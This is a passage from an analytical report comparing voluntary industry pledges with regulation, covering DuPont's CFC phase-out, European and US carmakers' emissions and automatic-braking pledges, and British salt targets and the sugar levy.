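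DuPont officials told Linden that they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow, and a recession had flattened the figures for the early 1980s. But DuPont was the largest producer and had helped set up the industry's system for reporting production, so it was in a better position to know than almost anyone. The dispute exposed another weakness in the pledge. Scientists relied partly on sales forecasts to assess the hazard, and they were getting those forecasts from DuPont, which had promised to act on the evidence.

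DuPont started looking for CFC substitutes in the mid-1970s, published its findings in 1980, and then almost entirely stopped looking. Linden puts its spending in the late 1970s at $15 million, while Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at about $70 million, and neither explains the difference. According to Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, manufacturers stopped their research around 1981. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of a rule that would make customers pay the higher price.

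In 1986 DuPont gave a similar explanation for stopping its research, saying that neither the market nor regulation had provided "the needed incentives". This was true, but the company had lobbied against the rule that would have provided them. Stopping also made the pledge harder to keep. DuPont estimated that, given the right incentives, it would need about five years to test substitutes, build factories and help customers change their equipment.

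### From limited support to a phase-out, 1986 to 1988

In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about the cause. Meanwhile, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for dropping its 1980 proposal. A settlement that reached the court in May 1986 gave the agency a year to propose a rule or justify not having one.

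That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of continued growth in production. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario. Steed and the alliance's director also believed that strict American regulation would come unless the industry acted first.

In September, after the alliance announced its own change of position, DuPont backed a treaty to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It did not accept that the condition in its pledge had been met. In a statement sent with a letter dated 26 September, it maintained that current emissions posed "no immediate hazard" and that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. Its only argument for a treaty was that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

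DuPont then pushed for a slower timetable than regulators wanted. The EPA sought a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont favoured a treaty weakened by compromise over a stricter American law. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required cutting certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. DuPont had made its support conditional on European producers gaining no advantage.

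Events moved quickly over the next six months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1987 | An expedition finds that chlorine compounds are the main cause of the Antarctic loss |
| February 1988 | Three US senators ask DuPont to stop making CFCs |
| 4 March 1988 | DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refuses |
| 14 March 1988 | The United States ratifies the Montreal Protocol by a unanimous vote |
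| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reports losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will phase out CFCs |

The Greenpeace paper quotes Heckert's refusal of the senators' request. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and that nobody had measured how much CFCs contributed to any change in ozone. *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the month of the senators' request but not the day; the other 1988 dates come from the documents themselves or from Nangle.

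Eleven days later the panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He may have kept its work confidential, or Heckert may have had some idea of the findings when he refused the senators. Once the findings were public, McFarland and Steed recommended cutting production, and senior managers agreed. Maxwell and Briscoe write that this took less than a week, though the panel's report and DuPont's statement are dated nine days apart.

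In 1988 DuPont kept producing CFCs but committed itself to ending production of the most damaging ones "by the turn of the century", according to a summary of *Du Pont's position on CFCs* by Joseph Glas, who ran the company's Freon division. Governments made this promise a legal requirement in June 1990, when they revised the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. President George Bush later moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. By then DuPont had gone from opposing binding rules to supporting them, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out. Its 1992 advertisement promised to stop sales "as soon as possible", but only in developed countries, a limit that the 1975 pledge had not mentioned.

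### Four explanations for the reversal

Each of the usual explanations implies something different about when DuPont should have acted.

| Explanation | When DuPont should have changed course |
|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | Soon after a major finding, whatever the prospects for a rule |
| The treaty and the threat of stricter rules | When rules became likely, with efforts slackening whenever they became unlikely |
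| Profitable substitutes | When it expected to be able to make them and a rule would force customers to buy them |
| Fear of liability | When the evidence became strong enough to use in court |

DuPont attributed its decision to the science. Dwight Bedsole, a company official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The panel's report removed the company's main argument, because scientists had now measured a loss far from Antarctica. But DuPont had not changed its position after the expedition's findings in October 1987, and it had backed limits in 1986 while insisting that the science was unsettled. Research on substitutes stopped around 1981, before the academy's lower estimates came out in 1982 and 1983, so those estimates don't excuse ending it.

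Even if Bedsole's testimony is accurate, it may not settle much. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made the commercial decision in 1986, when it turned towards substitutes, and that the panel's report only sped it up.

The threat of regulation fits the earlier dates better than the evidence does. DuPont stopped its research when the threat faded and resumed it in 1986, after a court deadline and treaty talks had revived the threat. The treaty alone does not explain the phase-out, since it required only a 50 per cent cut, and Heckert was still refusing to go further more than five months after countries signed it. But DuPont's officials recognised that the panel's findings would soon bring a faster timetable. The panel's report strengthened both the evidence and the threat of regulation, so the timing of the March announcement cannot show which mattered more.

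Profit helps to explain why DuPont wanted a worldwide rule. Its two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, DuPont could lose 70 per cent of its volume and still increase its revenue by half, although the substitutes also cost more to make. Only a few large companies had the skill and capital to produce them. But no customer would pay that price while a rival still sold CFCs. DuPont needed the rule to create a market for the substitutes, which is why low profits from CFCs had not been enough to change its position in 1980.

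Some people suspected that DuPont already had a substitute and was hiding it. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate chemicals. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them once the treaty was signed. Instead, the count was flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. Compared with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, patents on substitutes rose by about 400 per cent, or 135 per cent by a more cautious method. The version Dugoua published in 2025 also concludes that the treaty spurred the research. Counts for a whole industry could miss one company's secret, but DuPont could expect a profit without a finished product if it was confident that it could develop one before its competitors.

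The profits were less certain than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based solutions for cleaning circuit boards or stopped cleaning them. Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs and, over DuPont's objections, limited HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to ozone.

Fear of liability is the weakest of the four explanations. Someone with skin cancer would have struggled to prove that CFCs had caused it, let alone DuPont's CFCs, and a company afraid of such lawsuits is unlikely to have planned to keep making CFCs for up to 12 more years. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not mention liability. The timing would fit, though, because a company that kept selling CFCs after the panel's report would have had to explain its 1975 promise to a jury.

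The threat of regulation therefore best explains why DuPont changed direction, and expected profits explain why it chose to support a treaty. The panel's report probably explains little more than why the phase-out came in March 1988.

### What a better condition would have required

The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act also made action on ozone conditional on evidence. They required the head of the EPA to judge that evidence and propose rules for any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger public health. They did not require proof that harm had already occurred. The EPA still did very little for years, but campaigners could sue it and obtain a deadline, whereas the senators who wanted DuPont to keep its promise could only write to its chairman.

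Because DuPont had not defined what evidence would make it stop, it could keep asking for more. In 1979 it objected that nobody had detected any ozone loss, and by March 1988 it wanted a measurement of how much CFCs had contributed to the loss. Waiting for measured harm is especially damaging with a chemical that can stay in the atmosphere for up to 120 years. By Linden's count, companies around the world made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988, and much of that would go on destroying ozone long after production ended. When harm is this slow to appear, a promise to stop if the evidence comes in is useful only if predictions count as evidence.

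Predictions can also be wrong. Suppose DuPont had promised to stop within five years if the academy predicted an ozone loss above 5 per cent. The 16 per cent estimate would have triggered the promise by 1980, and three years later the company would have been closing factories because of a forecast that the academy had since cut to less than 5 per cent. Such a pledge would need a procedure for reviewing the decision if the evidence changed, preferably run by someone other than the company.

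DuPont could have prepared to keep its promise before the science was settled. It estimated that substitutes were about five years away. If it had continued researching them in 1981, and its customers had been willing to adapt their equipment, it might have had substitutes ready in 1986, the year it first supported limits.

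## Carmakers: one pledge missed and one kept

In 1998 European carmakers promised to meet a numerical target by a set date, and they missed it. Their promise was much more specific than that of DuPont, which never said what evidence would make it stop selling CFCs, or by when. In 2016 twenty carmakers, including several of the same companies, made and kept a promise in the United States about brakes.

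### The 1998 agreement on emissions

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. Environment ministers wanted to cut this to 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. Inside the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, the environment department favoured taxes or penalties, while the industry department preferred an agreement with the companies. In *Beyond Voluntary*, Milor (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of PSA, the French maker of Peugeot and Citroën cars. The archives include papers from the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA).

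Milor found that the Commission wanted a pledge more than the companies did. In 1997 the companies offered a cut of only 9.5 per cent by 2005, which the Commission rejected as "business as usual". At a workshop in Strasbourg in February 1998, the Commission showed them what a law might contain, including fines and trade bans, and made clear that it would accept nothing weaker than 140 grams. The companies also feared that the European Parliament, which had talked of 90 grams, would tighten any bill. Three weeks after the workshop, ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25 per cent from 1995.

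ACEA's text, attached to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998), described the pledge as a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation as long as the companies honoured it. The Commission announced in its *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) that it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the target or made too little progress, unless the causes were outside the industry's control. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach 140 grams by 2009.

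The target was an average across all ACEA members' cars, and no company had a target of its own. The companies had secretly divided up the cuts for their 1997 offer. Most would aim for a common level, while BMW, Daimler-Benz, Porsche and Volvo, whose cars emitted the most, would cut emissions by 15 per cent and still end up above that level. In 1998 the makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 grams to compensate for those four, and the Commission's competition department considered such a division illegal. Milor found no sign that the companies agreed on a new division.

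That encouraged free-riding. If a company with 5 per cent of sales had cut nothing, the industry's average would have been only about 2 grams higher. The Commission would not have exposed the company either, because the agreement kept individual companies' results out of the official reports. PSA objected even to an ACEA document that listed progress by company, saying it risked "opening the Pandora box".

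### How far emissions fell

The figures below are for new cars. The 1998 figure comes from Milor, the 2005 figure from DW's *EU Climate Goals Cut*, and the 2007 and 2008 figures from the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). The later figures include Asian carmakers and newer member states, so the series is approximate.

| Year | Average, grams per km | ACEA's target |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | |
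| 1998 | 178 | |
| 2003 | | 165–170 (an estimate only) |
| 2005 | 162 | |
| 2007 | 158.7 | |
| 2008 | 153.5 | 140 |

Carmakers therefore delivered about 70 per cent of the reduction they had promised, and the pledge probably accounts for only part of that. The fall in 2008 was the largest since monitoring began, but it came at the start of a recession and after the Commission had announced a binding rule. Much of the earlier improvement came from buyers switching to diesel cars, which use less fuel, rather than from the technical advances that ACEA had said would produce most of the reduction.

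The interim target gave little warning of the failure. If emissions fell steadily between 1998 and 2005, the average in 2003 was about 167 grams, inside the target range. But reaching that range took a cut of only 16 to 21 grams in the first eight years, which left 25 to 30 grams for the last five. ACEA had explained that progress would start slowly because new models take years to develop. That was reasonable, but it meant the companies could appear on course until it was almost too late to catch up.

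### Lobbying over the 2009 regulation

In August 2006 the Commission reported that emissions were falling too slowly. Within days ACEA said it opposed any law on the subject, adding that the agreement ran until 2008 and that final results would not be available before 2010. This account comes from *Car industry flexes its muscles, Commission bows down* (2007), a briefing by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

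The EU environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, wanted a binding limit of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2012, achieved through vehicle technology. On 26 January 2007 BMW, Volkswagen, DaimlerChrysler and the European arms of Ford and General Motors told the Commission's president in a letter that this was "technically unrealisable" and would drive jobs abroad. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, supported them. Twelve days after the letter, the Commission proposed a limit of 130 grams through vehicle technology and a further 10-gram cut from measures such as better tyres and biofuels. The lobbying almost certainly contributed to the weaker vehicle target, although the industry commissioner, Günter Verheugen, had his own objections.

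Fiat's chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, chaired ACEA, which called the Commission's proposal "arbitrary and too severe". This was odd, because Fiat's cars averaged 139 grams in 2005, meeting the 2008 target three years early, and the law would bind its heavier-polluting rivals. But in 1998 Fiat, PSA and Renault had feared that a law would set tougher limits for small cars than for large ones, and the final law did.

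The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave each manufacturer its own target, looser for those with heavier cars, and let companies pool their fleets to meet a target jointly. This settled in law how to divide the effort, which ACEA's members had been unable to agree on. The European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009) sets out the timetable and the fines. The 130-gram limit applied to 65 per cent of each company's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. A company that exceeded its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019, every excess gram cost €95. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 3 grams would have owed €45 million under the original scale and €285 million from 2019.

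The campaign group Transport & Environment headlined its report on the deal *MEPs capitulate on deadlines, targets and penalties on fuel efficiency deal*. Carmakers had won a weaker limit and three extra years to apply it to every car. Even so, the official average fell to about 120 grams by 2015, well below the limit. It fell by nearly 5 grams a year from 2008, compared with 2.5 under the pledge. Fuel prices and national car taxes may have helped. The true improvement was also smaller than these figures suggest, because they come from laboratory tests, and the gap between those tests and emissions on the road widened over the period.

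### The 2016 promise on brakes

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and an insurer-funded research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), challenged carmakers to fit it as standard. Six months later twenty companies, together holding more than 99 per cent of the American market, agreed (IIHS, 2016).

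Each company promised to equip at least 95 per cent of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded, in the production year that began in September 2022. The companies had three more years to equip heavier pickups and vans, up to 10,000 pounds. Each sent a letter of commitment and yearly progress reports to a public government docket, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports helped monitor their progress.

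By 2020 ten companies had met the main target and five were still below 50 per cent, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Chrysler vehicles, then went from 43 per cent in 2021 to 96 per cent in 2022. In the final year, General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent and Porsche from 70 to 96. All twenty companies met the deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Stellantis completed the last stage, for heavier vehicles, in the year to August 2026.

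IIHS research found that these systems, combined with a warning to the driver, cut rear-end crashes by half. The institute used this finding to estimate that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The pledge's own effect is less certain than that of the brakes, because half the companies finished more than two years early and some of them would probably have fitted the brakes anyway. IIHS also helped broker the pledge, though the insurers that fund the institute have good reason to want to know which features reduce claims.

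### A low bar and a late rule

Critics objected to how little the brakes had to do. A system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. A car that approached an obstacle at 25 and hit it at 15 could therefore pass. The systems did not have to detect pedestrians or prevent crashes at motorway speeds. Companies certified their own systems, and many went well beyond the minimum.

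The other complaint was that the pledge delayed a binding rule. Consumer advocates petitioned NHTSA for one early in 2016, and a year later the agency refused, citing the pledge among its reasons. This is direct evidence that the pledge helped forestall a rule, but it does not settle whether the public was worse off. NHTSA had estimated that the pledge would make the brakes standard three years sooner than a rule could, with 2025 as the earliest realistic date for a rule. Congress ordered a rule in November 2021, and NHTSA issued it in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Drivers got basic brakes early but may have waited longer for better ones. William Wallace of Consumer Reports was more positive in 2023, saying the companies' progress "sets the stage" for strong federal standards.

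The 2024 rule is far stricter than the pledge. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 miles per hour when a crash with another vehicle is imminent. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a law firm's summary of the dispute, reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

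The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked the agency to reconsider and got only minor changes. In January 2025 it sued to have the rule struck down. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the Alliance said it supported the technology but objected to the no-contact requirement, which it called "practically impossible with available technology". It cited the 2016 pledge as proof of good faith and claimed that companies had already fulfilled it, although Stellantis had not yet done so for its heavier vehicles. Consumer Reports, which had helped monitor the pledge, called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

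The suit is weak evidence that the companies had pledged in bad faith, because the rule required much more than they had promised. The association also proposed using the standard already in force in Europe instead, which allows a car to reduce the severity of a crash rather than always avoid it. In 2006, by contrast, ACEA had opposed any legislation.

The court put the case on hold in February 2025 to let the Trump administration review the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031 and opened a 60-day comment period, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

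NHTSA based the proposal on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Safety groups are not persuaded. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, pointed out in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking and that the industry had been given more than five years. The 90 per cent figure does not answer the industry's objection, since a car can have the system and still fail the new tests. Her point about time is stronger, because companies could have used those years to improve their systems.

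### Why the outcomes differed

| | Emissions, 1998 | Brakes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had a target | The industry as a whole | Each company |
| What the public could see | The industry's average | Each company's progress |
| What the promise required | A 25 per cent cut over 13 years | Fitting an existing device to 95 per cent of vehicles |
| What buyers rewarded | Often weight and power | Good safety ratings |
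| Result | Missed by 13.5 grams | Met |

Cost probably mattered a lot. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the industry spent more than a billion dollars developing the brakes. Americans buy roughly 15 million new vehicles a year, so development cost about $10 a vehicle over the seven years to the main deadline, not counting sensors and other parts. To cut emissions by a quarter, companies had to redesign engines or sell smaller cars, and BMW and Porsche would have had to give up much of their business to switch to smaller cars.

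Customer demand also differed between the two pledges. IIHS and Consumer Reports gave better ratings to cars with good automatic brakes, and carmakers could advertise those ratings. In Europe, the average new car kept getting heavier and more powerful until 2007, and ACEA blamed its failure partly on "weak demand for energy efficiency". Carmakers had influenced that demand through the cars they chose to build and advertise, so weak demand is only a partial excuse.

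Two pledges are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. But according to the braking figures, Stellantis, General Motors and Porsche left much of the work until the last year or two, which they would not have done if customer demand had been enough. This late rush suggests that having their own deadline, with their names in a public table, made a difference.

In 2023 General Motors had automatic braking on 98 per cent of its lighter vehicles but only 6 per cent of its heavier ones. The final target was 95 per cent of a company's whole output, with no separate figure for heavy vehicles, so General Motors met it two years early. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) acknowledges this loophole. Heavy pickups may be harder to equip, but Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already fitted the brakes to all of theirs. The company-wide target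 let General Motors leave most of its heavier vehicles without automatic braking, much as ACEA's average let some companies rely on others.

The companies kept their 2016 promise partly because it required little. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, wrote in 2024 that only one vehicle in NHTSA's own tests had met the new rule's stopping requirements. If the companies had promised in 2016 to meet those requirements, nearly all of them would have missed their deadline, even with the same public reporting. The threat of a law does not explain why this pledge was kept and the other missed, since the Commission had explicitly threatened legislation in writing.

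## British food companies: voluntary targets compared with a tax

Britain has used both voluntary targets and a tax to reduce sugar in similar products, which allows a closer comparison than the two car pledges do. Before that, it ran two voluntary programmes on salt, one led by a public agency and one largely by companies.

### Salt targets set by a public agency

Most of the salt people in rich countries eat is already in their bread, cereal and other processed food when they buy it. In 1994 a government advisory committee recommended that people eat less than 6 grams of salt a day to reduce heart disease and strokes. The health department rejected the advice in 1996. *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* reports that people felt this decision reflected "stiff industry opposition". In response, specialists in salt and blood pressure founded a campaign group, Consensus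 Action on Salt and Health (CASH).

The Food Standards Agency, a public body independent of ministers, took up salt reduction in 2003. *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015) describes how its programme worked. The agency divided processed food into 85 categories and in 2006 published a salt target for each, usually a cut of 10 to 20 per cent, for companies to meet by 2010. It planned to review progress after two years and then set lower targets. All companies had the same targets, and the cuts were small enough that customers could get used to them without noticing. MacGregor chaired CASH, which had helped design the programme, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

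According to *To Legislate or Not to Legislate?*, the agency set each target at a level that the less salty products in the category had already reached, which made it hard for a company to argue that a target was technically impossible. Besides collecting companies' own reports, the agency kept a database of the salt in foods and ran surveys that measured people's salt intake from urine collected over 24 hours. The targets were voluntary, though ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory if companies did not comply.

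Average salt intake fell from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 grams in 2011. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*, the agency had originally aimed for 6 grams by 2010, so the country achieved about 40 per cent of the intended reduction. The salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57 per cent between 2004 and 2011, according to the same paper. The salt in bread fell by 20 per cent in the decade to 2011.

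The agency also ran a public education campaign, but changes to recipes probably mattered more. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, a study of food diaries from 2008–09 and 2016–17, attributes almost nine-tenths of the fall in the saltiness of people's diets to changes in the products, and the rest to people choosing different food. Some companies might have cut salt anyway, and there was no comparison group because the programme covered the whole country. But companies changed many kinds of food at once, in line with published targets, so the programme was probably responsible for much of the reduction.

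### The Responsibility Deal

In 2010 a new coalition government moved nutrition policy from the agency to the Department of Health. In 2011 the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies and other organisations chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes him as saying that such partnerships would "secure more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

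Companies helped write the pledges. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) reports that business representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal in 2013. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew from the alcohol group before the launch because they thought it put the industry's interests first. The deal had no sanctions for companies that broke a pledge or stayed out.

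The Department of Health paid for an independent evaluation by researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, examined six food pledges. Each organisation that signed most of these had to submit a plan of what it would do. Two researchers read each plan separately and judged whether the deal had prompted the actions in it, then settled any disagreements between them. They counted 312 actions:

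| Judgement | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The deal probably prompted it | 82 | 26% |
| The deal may have prompted it | 116 | 37% |
| The company had already done it or begun it | 114 | 37% |

Almost half of the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers did not attribute any of those changes to the deal. The 2012 salt targets were set before the deal, so companies had already started working towards them.

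These judgements rely on companies' descriptions of their own plans. A carelessly written plan could have made a new action look old, although Knai and colleagues thought this unlikely. They took the plans at face value, which favoured the deal. Checking what companies later did was harder, because many progress reports were missing or vague, and the 2014 reports had replaced the 2013 ones on the department's website.

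Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the deal's food group, welcomed the evaluation. She told Just Food, a trade publication, that at least a third and possibly two-thirds of the pledges were new actions, and that some existing work might have stopped without the deal. Her upper figure is close to the evaluation's 63 per cent (26 plus 37), but her lower figure is higher than its 26 per cent. Her point about existing work is reasonable, because a public promise can make it harder to abandon a project halfway. The evaluation could not measure that benefit.

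The deal also did little in its other areas. It probably prompted 11 per cent of the actions on alcohol, 15 per cent of those on exercise and 7 per cent of those on health at work. One business representative told the evaluators that 99 per cent of a long list of pledges would be "what people are doing, anyway".

Companies told the evaluators that they had joined to meet their social responsibility commitments, to improve their reputations and, to a lesser extent, to prevent regulation. They may have played down the last motive when talking to researchers paid by the government. Some also complained about free-riding, and a few food companies said in the press that they would prefer regulation because it would bind their competitors.

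### Salt intake before and after 2011

In 2019 Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated how the change of programme had affected people's health. Using urine surveys of adults aged 19 to 64 from 2000–01, 2006, 2008, 2011 and 2014, they compared the trend in salt intake before the deal with the trend after it began (an interrupted time series analysis). Before the deal, men's daily intake was falling by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12 grams. From 2011 to 2014, intake fell by 0.11 grams a year for men and 0.07 grams for women, a little over half as fast.

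They then simulated the English population twice, once with the slower decline and once with the earlier decline continuing. The slower decline led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease, such as heart attacks and strokes, and 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If nothing changed, it would lead to another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025.

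The evidence for the slowdown is thin. Only two of the surveys covered the period after the change, one of them in the deal's first year, and each survey tested different people. The disease estimates assume that salt intake would have kept falling in a straight line, an assumption that Alun Hughes, a physiologist at University College London, called plausible but "impossible to verify" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Companies tend to make the easiest cuts first, so the decline might have slowed under any programme. When Laverty and colleagues assumed that salt intake would have levelled off gradually, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases fell to 6,100 by 2018 and 14,000 from 2019 to 2025.

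Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist at King's College London, doubted the link with stomach cancer and thought the benefits of eating less salt were overestimated. He declared past consulting work and other ties to food companies. Francesco Cappuccio, who headed the British and Irish Hypertension Society, acknowledged that the data could not prove causation but found the results unsurprising. The food diaries show that salt intake fell by 16 per cent between 2008–09 and 2016–17, so progress did not stop. But that period includes the end of the old programme as well as the deal, so the decline could still have slowed under the deal.

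Progress might also have slowed because companies that had met their 2012 salt targets had no new ones to aim for. MacGregor and colleagues report that Lansley wanted to scrap the 2012 targets and, after CASH lobbied him to keep them, refused to set new ones for 2014. The government set targets for 2017 after he left the department, but many were weaker than it had first suggested. MacGregor and colleagues attribute this to "apparent food industry lobbying", but they had a stake in the dispute and cite no company documents to support the claim.

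Because both programmes were voluntary, the slowdown does not show that a law would have worked better. If the slowdown was real, the most likely causes are the missing targets, the weaker monitoring and the loss of the earlier threat of legislation. These changed at about the same time, so the surveys cannot separate their effects.

### A sugar target and a sugar tax

In 2016 the government challenged companies to cut sugar by 20 per cent by 2020 in the foods that contributed most to children's sugar intake, including biscuits, cereals and chocolate. A public agency set the target and measured the results, as in the first salt programme.

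The same year, the government announced the Soft Drinks Industry Levy, a tax that took effect in April 2018. Companies initially paid 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 18 pence on those with at least 5 but less than 8 grams. A company that sold a million litres of lemonade with 9 grams would owe £240,000, but nothing if it cut the sugar to 4.9 grams. The tax is compulsory, but it doesn't require companies to cut sugar, so Coca-Cola could keep its original recipe and pay.

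*Sugar reduction* (2022), the government's final report on the voluntary programme, gives results for both. The figures below are for products bought to take home, weighted by sales:

| Products | Measure | Period | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax | 2015–2020 | −46% |
| All foods in the programme | Voluntary target of 20% | 2015–2020 | −3.5% |
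| Breakfast cereals | Same | 2015–2020 | −14.9% |
| Yogurts | Same | 2015–2020 | −13.5% |
| Biscuits | Same | 2015–2020 | −3.1% |
| Chocolate | Same | 2015–2020 | −0.9% |
| Packaged milk-based drinks | Voluntary target of 20% by 2021 | 2017–2020 | −29.7% |

Total sugar sold in the foods rose by 7.1 per cent, partly because people bought more to eat at home during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. By contrast, the sugar sold in levied drinks fell by 39.8 per cent between 2015 and 2024, even though people bought 13.5 per cent more of these drinks, according to Action on Sugar's *New statistics reveal significant sugar reduction*, a campaign group's summary of official figures.

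Much of the change came before any company had paid the tax. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* (2020) reports a 30 per cent fall in the sugar sold per person in soft drinks between 2015 and 2018. Companies had two years between the tax's announcement and its start to change their recipes. But a fall measured from 2015, like the 33/50 programme's reductions measured from 1988, includes any cuts companies were already making.

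### Comparing drinks with solid food

The gap between 46 and 3.5 per cent exaggerates the advantage of a tax. Sugar in lemonade mostly provides sweetness, so a company can replace it with water and a little artificial sweetener. Sugar also gives a biscuit bulk, texture and colour, and it can make up half the weight of a chocolate bar. A tax on chocolate would probably have reduced its sugar by more than 0.9 per cent but by far less than 46 per cent.

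Milk-based drinks are a better comparison because they are also liquids but were exempt from the levy. Their makers beat the voluntary target a year early. The average sugar content of these drinks fell by about 11 per cent a year over three years, compared with 12 per cent a year over five years for the levied drinks. On these figures, the voluntary target worked almost as well as the tax.

However, the makers of milk drinks were at risk of losing their exemption from the levy. The Treasury had said it would review the exemption in 2020 and take account of how much sugar they had removed. They could also use sweeteners and recipes that other drinks companies had already tested on customers. Their success therefore does not show what a voluntary target would have achieved without the levy. Meanwhile, the average sugar content of milkshakes served in cafés and restaurants rose by 12.7 per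 cent.

Makers of cereals and yogurts achieved about two-thirds or more of the target without a tax, while other companies barely changed their products. This suggests that the type of food was not the only obstacle. The levy probably did much more for soft drinks than a voluntary target alone would have, but the table does not show how much more.

A tax with a threshold also encourages companies to cut sugar to just below the threshold and no further. About 8 per cent of the soft drinks sold, by volume, now contain just under 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, compared with 2 per cent before the levy, according to the economic research institute IFS. In its 2025 budget, the government responded by lowering the threshold to 4.5 grams from January 2028 and ending the exemption for milk-based drinks. IFS estimates that these changes will make another 12 per cent of the market subject to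 the tax.

### Lobbying against the levy

In November 2015, when health campaigners were calling for a sugar tax, the British Soft Drinks Association pledged that the industry would cut the calories in its products by 20 per cent by 2020. The government announced the tax four months later anyway.

The association then campaigned against the levy under the slogan "Face the Facts, Can the Tax". It argued that companies were already cutting sugar and that a tax on one type of product would do little to reduce obesity. It also commissioned and publicised a forecast from the consultancy Oxford Economics that the levy would eliminate about 4,000 jobs. The rise in the volume of drinks sold makes a collapse in business unlikely, although sales figures do not measure employment.

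A company could sincerely plan to cut calories by a fifth and still object to paying tax on the remaining sugar. But the industry's claim that the tax was unnecessary looks weak in hindsight, because the drinks covered by the tax lost far more than a fifth of their sugar, and the threshold at which the tax began clearly influenced how companies changed their recipes.

### The advertising law and its delays

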